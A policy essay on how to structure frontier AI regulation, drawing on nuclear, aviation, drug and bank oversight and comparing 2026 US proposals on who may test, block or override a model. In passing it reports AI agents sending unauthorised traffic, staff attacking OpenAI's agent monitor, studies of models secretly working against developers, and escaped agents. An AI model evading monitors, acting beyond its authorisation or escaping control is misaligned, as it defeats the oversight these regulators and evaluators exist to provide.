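From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. Its five commissioners served fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for cause, so it had the kind of independence people now want for an AI agency. In the mid-1960s its experts estimated that a severe accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania, and the commission kept the estimate from the public until 1973. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted emergency cooling systems would work as well as the commission assumed.

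Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to another agency. The split helped less than its supporters had hoped. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, which had inherited many staff from the old commission. The NRC then expanded its programme of resident inspectors, who work full-time at a single plant.

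Since 2025 the pressure has come from the White House. That May, President Trump ordered the NRC to reorganise and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause. The NRC may well have been too slow, but its remaining members now know that a commissioner the president dislikes can be dismissed.

Japan's nuclear regulator never had such independence. It was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and its staff moved between regulating and promoting. In July 2012, parliament's commission on the 2011 Fukushima accident called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco, the plant's owner. The regulator and Tepco had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the site, but the regulator did not order any changes. In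 the early 1990s, a separate safety commission had asked the power companies to draft the reasons why they need not prepare for a long blackout.

In September 2012 Japan created a new nuclear regulator under the environment ministry, with five commissioners whom the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. The law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Owners had to show that each reactor met new safety standards before restarting it, so reactors now stayed closed by default. In November 2024 the regulator formally refused a restart for the first time.

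The House bill would repeat for AI part of the arrangement that failed in both countries. It would give the power to issue stop orders to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business.

### Boeing's own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do some of its work. From 2009, a unit within Boeing certified many parts of the company's aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid the unit's employees. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

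The 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, long enough to lose the aircraft. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

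Better information alone would not have prevented the second crash. After the first, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, yet it let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software.

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA more say over which of their employees act on its behalf, and set penalties for managers who interfere with those employees. The FAA also took over the final inspection of each new MAX, then handed some of that work back to Boeing in September 2025. It still delegates because it has too few engineers to do all the work itself, and an AI regulator would face the same problem.

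### Deadlines for drug reviews

In 1992 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% range from 1.3 to 27.8.

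FDA officials disputed some of the data, but in 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Their evidence suggested that reviewers had cut short their final deliberations. The FDA had enough legal power and expert staff, but it missed problems because it had promised to finish by a certain date.

A missed deadline would matter even more under the framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026, which would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI did not finish in time. By contrast, a drug company has to wait for the FDA's approval of a new drug even if the FDA is late.

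### Supervision on the bank model

Bank regulators narrow the information gap by stationing examiners inside the largest banks. The examiners read internal documents, attend meetings and question employees, and they can order a bank to fix problems they find. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes similar supervision for AI. The law would require developers to submit to supervision before training a model above a computing threshold. Supervisors would begin by collecting information and spreading good safety practices among companies. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, demand changes or revoke a licence. They would also learn about unannounced models that developers use internally.

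Supervision gives officials a lot of discretion, so Wills argues in a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, that it should be used only when no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters enough to justify the risks of discretion, and supervision can actually achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The last is the most doubtful, since Wills says supervisors need enough expertise to challenge developers, a clearly limited remit and very good information security. Outsiders with access to several laboratories are an obvious target for thieves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, had two security incidents in 2026, according to its *Updates*, although it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

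Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, wants a new federal office to put examiners in each frontier laboratory from the earliest stages of a model's design. They would run stress tests using secret scenarios, as the Federal Reserve does with banks, and a developer's staff would have to show that they could override a system or shut it down. Lead examiners would move to another company after three years, not the five allowed by the agency that supervises national banks, because Hughes thinks AI changes too quickly. Rotation makes it harder for an examiner to become too friendly with a company, but each move also wastes some of what she has learned about its systems.

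Hughes admits that bank supervisors have sometimes found a danger and done too little about it. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a business professor, to study its failures before the financial crisis, and he found its examiners too deferential to the banks. One person he interviewed reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Switzerland's regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. In both countries the supervisors had access and legal authority but were reluctant to use them.

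### What the companies have allowed

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but distinguish an evaluator from a supervisor. A bank must pay its supervisor, which can begin with a question and move on to a warning and then an order. The AI companies' evaluators can ask questions and publish, but they have no power to stop anything.

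Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to this kind of commercial tie. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the staff who run the account may still want to keep it.

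METR got better terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that since October, six METR staff have had Anthropic's computers, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Newer evaluators get less access, and some need Anthropic's approval to publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

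A METR project that began before the September promise shows how much redactions can matter. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year before. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. No outsider could have learned this from public documents. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

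Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it is a reason to show the evidence to a public official bound to secrecy, and Anthropic should not be the only judge of what to remove.

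OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

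The terms are more restrictive than Altman's promise suggested. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can interview and may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's commitment.

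Even generous access can leave evaluators with more material than they can read. Two people from METR and one from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A regulator in the same position would be investigating AI with the help of agents it didn't fully trust either.

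### Staff and money

For the 2024 financial year, Congress let the Commerce Department spend up to $10 million on the institute that later became CAISI. That would pay for ten good engineers at Thomas's estimate of industry pay, with nothing left for computing. Press reports in 2025 put the institute's staff in the dozens at most. METR, by comparison, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026.

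Britain took the job more seriously. Its institute began in 2023 with £100 million and, according to its website, has since had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but low for a frontier laboratory. Some people will accept less money for interesting work with a public purpose, as Wills hopes, but a regulator that depends on this will probably keep losing experienced staff to the companies it tests.

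Extra staff can quickly help with narrow tasks. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new weaknesses.

### Reviews that finish too late

Broader reviews take much longer. On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, just over 16 weeks earlier. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. By then the warning was out of date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training one new model in August or September and another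 in September or October.

The same thing had happened in the spring. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report came out on 8 May, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the review did not cover Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April. METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the older models, but by May Mythos mattered more.

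A rough calculation shows how quickly a regulator could fall behind. Suppose six developers each finish a new model every two months, or 36 models a year in total. A regulator with two teams, each taking 11 weeks per review, would complete about nine. METR spent its 11 weeks on a whole company's research, so reviewing one model might take less time, but even four-week reviews would leave ten models unreviewed each year. If developers could release any model whose review was late, they would have little reason to fear a strict test.

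Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. They are concerned about "review debt", which builds up when a developer starts on the next model before anyone has resolved the important questions about the last one, but they don't think a review must take less time than training. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. These engineers were employees with full access, so an outside regulator would probably have taken longer.

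Their remedy is to specify which parts of a review must be complete before the developer may take its next major step. A slow review then delays the developer, so it has a reason to answer questions promptly. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to improve later ones would have a similar effect, but 60 days is less than the 11 weeks METR needed. Making developers wait would also let an understaffed or overcautious regulator hold up the whole industry, so the regulator would need enough reviewers from the start.

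### Which weaknesses depend on the kind of body

| Weakness | How much the kind of body matters | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to promote the industry | A lot, and a government department is most exposed | Giving promotion to somebody else |
| Pressure from the head of government | A lot, though a US federal commission now has little more protection than a department | Control by a state, or published findings |
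| Dependence on firms for money or appointments | A lot, and evaluators whom the firms choose are most exposed | A compulsory levy and outside appointments |
| Staff who hope to work for the firms | Little | Better pay, rotation and a waiting period before changing sides |
| Evidence that the firm has selected | Little, if the body has legal powers of access | A right to see all records and question any employee |
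| Reviews slower than development | Hardly at all | More reviewers, and a rule that the developer must wait |

The choice of body mainly affects who can put pressure on it. The Atomic Energy Commission had protected commissioners, Japan's regulator was part of a ministry, and the FAA let company employees act for it, but all three had trouble getting unwelcome facts to someone who would act on them. An elected AI commissioner would need the same test records as an appointed one, and would act just as late if the records took four months to analyse.

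A public body has one advantage in getting information. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals, and one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator from working inside two laboratories at once. A federal examiner who leaks trade secrets can go to prison, so a developer has less reason to refuse her access. She could then compare how several companies handle the same danger and notice when one is leaving something out. But Congress would have to give her the right to enter, which neither CAISI nor the British institute has.

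## How proposed laws divide the powers among several bodies

Congress could give one body the power to test models inside the laboratories and another the power to block them. It could also separate four other powers: deciding how much risk is acceptable, turning that decision into standards, overriding a decision to block a model, and reviewing decisions in court. Most American proposals of 2026 divide these powers in some way, so few can be classed simply as government control, an independent agency or self-regulation.

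### The proposals in December 2026

None of the federal proposals has become law. The FRONTIER Act dates from 23 July. The House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

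The House plans of November 2026 are less settled. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Three other House members released an outline of a separate bill on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

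Anthropic's draft bill is still a private document, and the company's chief executive has since asked for stronger powers to block models. OpenAI's 2 June blueprint and the framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, are proposals that a member of Congress would have to turn into a bill. Senator Maria Cantwell's 7 October framework is also only an outline, but she is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and may chair it from January.

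Unlike the other proposals, Illinois's SB 315 has become law. It made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 (Tam, *United States*).

Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a federal bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to overcome a veto. With 56 senators and 259 representatives, the Democrats would need four Republican senators to pass a bill that the president accepted. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

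In the table, "goal" means the acceptable amount of risk, and "override" means the power to allow a release that someone else has blocked.

| Text | Sets the goal | Writes standards | Tests | Stops a model | Overrides a stop | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Congress: benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | An Under Secretary of Commerce sets minimums for developers' safety plans | Licensed private verifiers, hired by the largest developers | Commerce Secretary | Nobody else, though the Secretary can withdraw the order | Federal court in Washington, once the order is final |
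| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | No reported change | States could be stricter | Adds audits of self-improvement | No reported change | No reported change | No reported change |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress, through a numerical trigger | Developers, in published safety plans | Developers and registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Nobody | The judge decides from the start |
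| OpenAI's blueprint | Congress names the risks | CAISI, alongside developers' own safety plans | CAISI and private assessors it certifies | Only the developer | The developer may reject CAISI's advice | None described |
| ARI's framework | Congress lists the risks, and the regulator defines adequate safety | Federal regulator | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | A named senior official | Nobody, but the order lapses without a court's support | A court, starting within 72 hours |
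| Cantwell's framework | Congress names the catastrophic harms | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Government and independent experts | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Illinois SB 315 | State legislature | Developers, in published safety plans | Private auditors, from 2028 | No stop order among its main provisions | Nothing to override | Ordinary courts |

None of these proposed laws would let a president openly override a decision to block a model. A president who wanted the model released would have to persuade or dismiss the official responsible, which is easier to do quietly.

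### Who could stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could stop a model, and in practice so could the president, who can dismiss the Secretary. The bill tries to rule out other routes by barring every other official, "including the President", from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to strike down any attempt. But the ban applies only when the official acts for that reason. A president who sent another letter like the one Anthropic received in June could cite espionage or trade instead, and a judge would have to decide whether this was the real reason.

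The same clause could cause trouble if Congress also passed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a company to act. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders applies despite any other law on the subject that does not expressly mention that section. Unless Congress linked the two bills, a developer could argue during an emergency that an order from Homeland Security was unenforceable.

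The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give a role to a third department, the Department of Energy. Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to join the department's evaluation programme before releasing them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The fine for releasing a model without joining would be at least $1 million a day, according to the text on Congress.wiki. This would give the department a strong hold over a developer that refuses a test, but blocking a model that took the test and did badly would require a separate power.

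Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would need a judge's approval to stop a model. ARI would let one official stop a model immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, and it would remain in force while the judge considered it, up to a fixed limit. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or imminent. Officials could act quickly in an emergency, but they could not keep a model off the market for months on their own authority.

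MeriTalk reports that Cantwell's framework calls for audits before release to check that developers meet federal safeguards, but does not mention who would act on a bad result. Under the Illinois law, an auditor's criticism does not automatically affect a release. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

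The FRONTIER Act also requires developers to report dangers that the government may have no power to act on. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident do not require any harm. For example, a developer would have to tell the Commerce Department if it lost control of a model, even if the model had done no damage. But the Secretary could stop the model only on finding an imminent risk of a catastrophe, so even ten reports of escaped agents in a year might not give him the power to act on any of them.

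### A failed test and a foreign rival

The differences matter most when there is a strong argument for allowing the release of a model that has failed testing. In a hypothetical case, an American developer plans to release a model in three weeks, but the model fails because testers find that it gives untrained people substantial help in making a biological weapon. A Chinese company is about to release a similar model. The American developer argues that terrorists will soon have the same help and that blocking its model will only drive its customers to the Chinese company.

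#### Under the FRONTIER Act

This bill does not bar a developer from releasing a model that fails the test. The developer must follow its own published safety plan, however, and it risks a fine of up to $1 million a day if it releases a model that the plan rules out. It may change the plan and publish its justification up to 30 days later. The new plan would still have to meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, so whether it could allow the release depends largely on how specific those requirements are about biological weapons.

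The developer's private verifier then considers whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill does not define these benefits, and a verifier might count staying ahead of China as one. If the verifier concludes instead that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary.

The Secretary can issue a provisional order before his staff finish a technical assessment. He must normally give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but he can skip this step if the danger leaves no time. The order lasts up to 45 days, during which the developer can get a hearing inside the department but can raise only constitutional objections in court. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it if he finds that the danger continues. The developer can challenge a final order before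 a judge, who may set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order remains in force during the lawsuit unless the judge suspends it, so a determined Secretary could keep the model off the market for at least four months.

A Secretary reluctant to act on a referral could leave it unanswered, because the bill's section on emergency orders sets no deadline for a reply and does not require him to explain a decision not to act. He would have to publish final orders, renewals and withdrawals, but not refusals. This is where political pressure is most likely to weaken the bill, particularly if the president worries about China.

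The definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a biological weapon only if this help "is not publicly available". Once a rival's Chinese model is public, a developer could argue that the model has made such help available, so the definition no longer covers it. But another clause suggests the opposite, because it excludes public information only when people can get it from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A judge would have to reconcile the two clauses. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a few words to the definition.

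#### Under OpenAI's blueprint

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the answer would come sooner, because CAISI could not block the release or delay it past a deadline. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded.

Under the blueprint, the limit is weak from the start because nobody outside the company can enforce it. The developer would have to defend its decision in public, which has some value. It could not point to a regulator's approval as justification, and OpenAI opposes blanket protection from lawsuits over severe harm. But lawsuits come after the harm, and a company cannot pay for the damage from a pandemic. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using models that have not had a recognised evaluation, but as written, this would not exclude a model that had failed one.

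OpenAI writes in the same document that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", but its blueprint leaves this decision to the laboratory that made the model. OpenAI wants CAISI to take on duties gradually, so it might answer that the agency is too new to have the power to block models. That is a fair reason for delay, but the blueprint does not set a date or condition for giving CAISI this power.

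ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would make it easier to hold back the model in this case. Every developer's safety plan would have to state the conditions for stopping, and the regulator could not lower the level of safety it had already set. If people disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to wait until they settled the question, so the model would stay on hold if an official did nothing.

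### The same case with the powers fully divided

One possible arrangement would go further than any of these proposals. Congress would set the acceptable risk, and a technical body would decide whether each model meets it. The government could openly override the technical body for a short period, and a court would check that everyone had followed the rules. A model that failed would stay blocked unless the government overrode the decision.

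Congress might decide that a model must not raise untrained people's success rate on a set of test tasks by more than five percentage points. It would then have to specify which tools the people without the model may use. Suppose that 10% succeed with the tools that are public today and 25% succeed with the American model. The model fails, because the difference is 15 points. If the Chinese model then raises the success rate with public tools to 22%, the difference falls to three points and the American model passes, though it is no safer than before.

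A moving comparison like this would let the least careful developer in the world weaken the limit for everyone. Congress could instead compare every model with the tools available on a fixed date. The American model would then still fail, and the Chinese release would affect only the government's decision about an override. Elected politicians should choose between the two comparisons, because the choice depends partly on how much risk to accept to keep up.

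The technical body would run the test and block the model. Under its narrow mandate, it could not consider China, so its staff could refuse a minister who asked them to do so.

The president could then allow the release for 30 days by signing a public order that gives the reasons. The order should cover only access through the developer's own servers, not publication of the weights. After 30 days, the block would return unless Congress voted to lift it.

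An override might be right. If terrorists can already use an equally helpful Chinese model, blocking the American one prevents less harm. But that is a better argument after the Chinese release than before it. Suppose releasing the American model is worth 5 now or 4 in a month, and would do expected harm of 2 if the Chinese company releases its model and 8 if it does not. If p is the chance that the Chinese company goes ahead within the month, the average result is

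- 5 − 2p − 8(1 − p) = 6p − 3 for releasing now
- p × (4 − 2) = 2p for waiting, and releasing only if the Chinese company does

Waiting is better whenever p is below 75%. Companies often announce models and then delay them, so a president who relied on a rumour would often be wrong. A statute could require the rival's model to be in use before allowing an override on these grounds.

The developer or a member of the public could ask a court to check whether the technical body ran the test the law requires, or whether the president met the conditions for an override. The judge would not reassess the danger. The statute should also specify whether the model stays blocked during the lawsuit, because if the model has already been available for six months when the court rules, a ruling against its release would have little effect.

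The president could abuse the override in this arrangement. He could cite secret intelligence that the Chinese company was about to act, and few people could check it. He could also issue a new order every 30 days. The FRONTIER Act bars the Secretary from repeating a provisional stop order unless the facts are materially different, and Congress could apply the same rule to overrides.

A more serious problem is that an American president who can dismiss the technical body's heads could quietly get the model released without using the public override. The override only works if the president can't bypass it, for instance because the body belongs to a state or because a court must approve any release after a failed test. Countries that can protect their regulators from dismissal could adopt the arrangement largely unchanged.

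### What division achieves and what it costs

Dividing the powers lets politicians choose how much risk to accept without also judging the test results, and it makes abuse harder. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a government with broad power to shut models down could use it against companies whose models produce content it dislikes, and calls for officials to defend every shutdown before a judge. The events of June make such abuse a reasonable concern.

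Adding a judge does not always make control stricter or fairer. The effect depends on whether the judge has to agree to a stop or can order one alone. Suppose three bodies each want to stop a dangerous model 80% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, and that they make their mistakes independently. If all three must agree, they stop a dangerous model about 51% of the time and a safe one 0.1% of the time. If any one of them can order a stop, those figures rise to about 99% and 27%.

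| Who can stop a model | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 80% | 10% |
| Three bodies, if all agree | 51% | 0.1% |
| Any one of three bodies | 99% | 27% |

Anthropic's draft has the structure of the middle row, with two decisions needed instead of three. It protects developers well against an unjustified order but also makes a dangerous model less likely to be stopped. A developer can avoid a stop order by persuading just one of the bodies, while supporters of the order have to persuade all of them. With the structure in the bottom row, the developer has to persuade every body, and a competitor that wants to delay the developer's release has to persuade only one. The differences would be smaller in practice than in the table, because the bodies would read the same test results and make many of the same mistakes.

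Each additional body also gives firms another decision-maker to lobby. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could try to influence the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, the licensing of verifiers, its own verifier's opinion and the Secretary's decision. Succeeding with just one of these might be enough for the release to go ahead.

Voters would also find it harder to know whom to blame. If a model did terrible harm under that bill, the Secretary could say that no verifier had referred the model to him, and the verifier could say that it had followed the method in its plan, which the Under Secretary had approved. Injured people usually could not sue the verifier either, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. ARI would remove any such protection once the government relied mainly on private verifiers. Congress could make responsibility clearer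 by naming one person who must sign each decision to release or block a model after a failed test.

Delays would begin before any model is tested, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, who would then have to apply, hire staff and learn the work. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the industry of private assessors in OpenAI's blueprint would also have to start from nothing, and that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be both faster and more independent. ARI would have the government do all the examinations at first, and bring in private verifiers only for subjects where it had confirmed that enough good ones existed. This order seems better, provided that Congress pays for the examiners.

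Divisions among congressional committees have already made it harder to pass AI legislation. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its drafters split it into 11 bills to avoid this. By mid-September none of the bills had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". A law that split oversight of five agencies among five committees would be slow to pass and to correct.

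The proposals also differ on how to divide power between Washington and the states. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing their own rules on developers' disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among the Act's targets. If Congress passed this version before 2028, it could prevent the audits in Illinois from starting. OpenAI also wants one national framework. Developers would then have a single set of rules to follow, but the country would lose the only regulators that a president cannot dismiss. ARI and Trahan's revised bill would let stricter state laws stand, so states could still enforce them if a federal official gave way to a developer.
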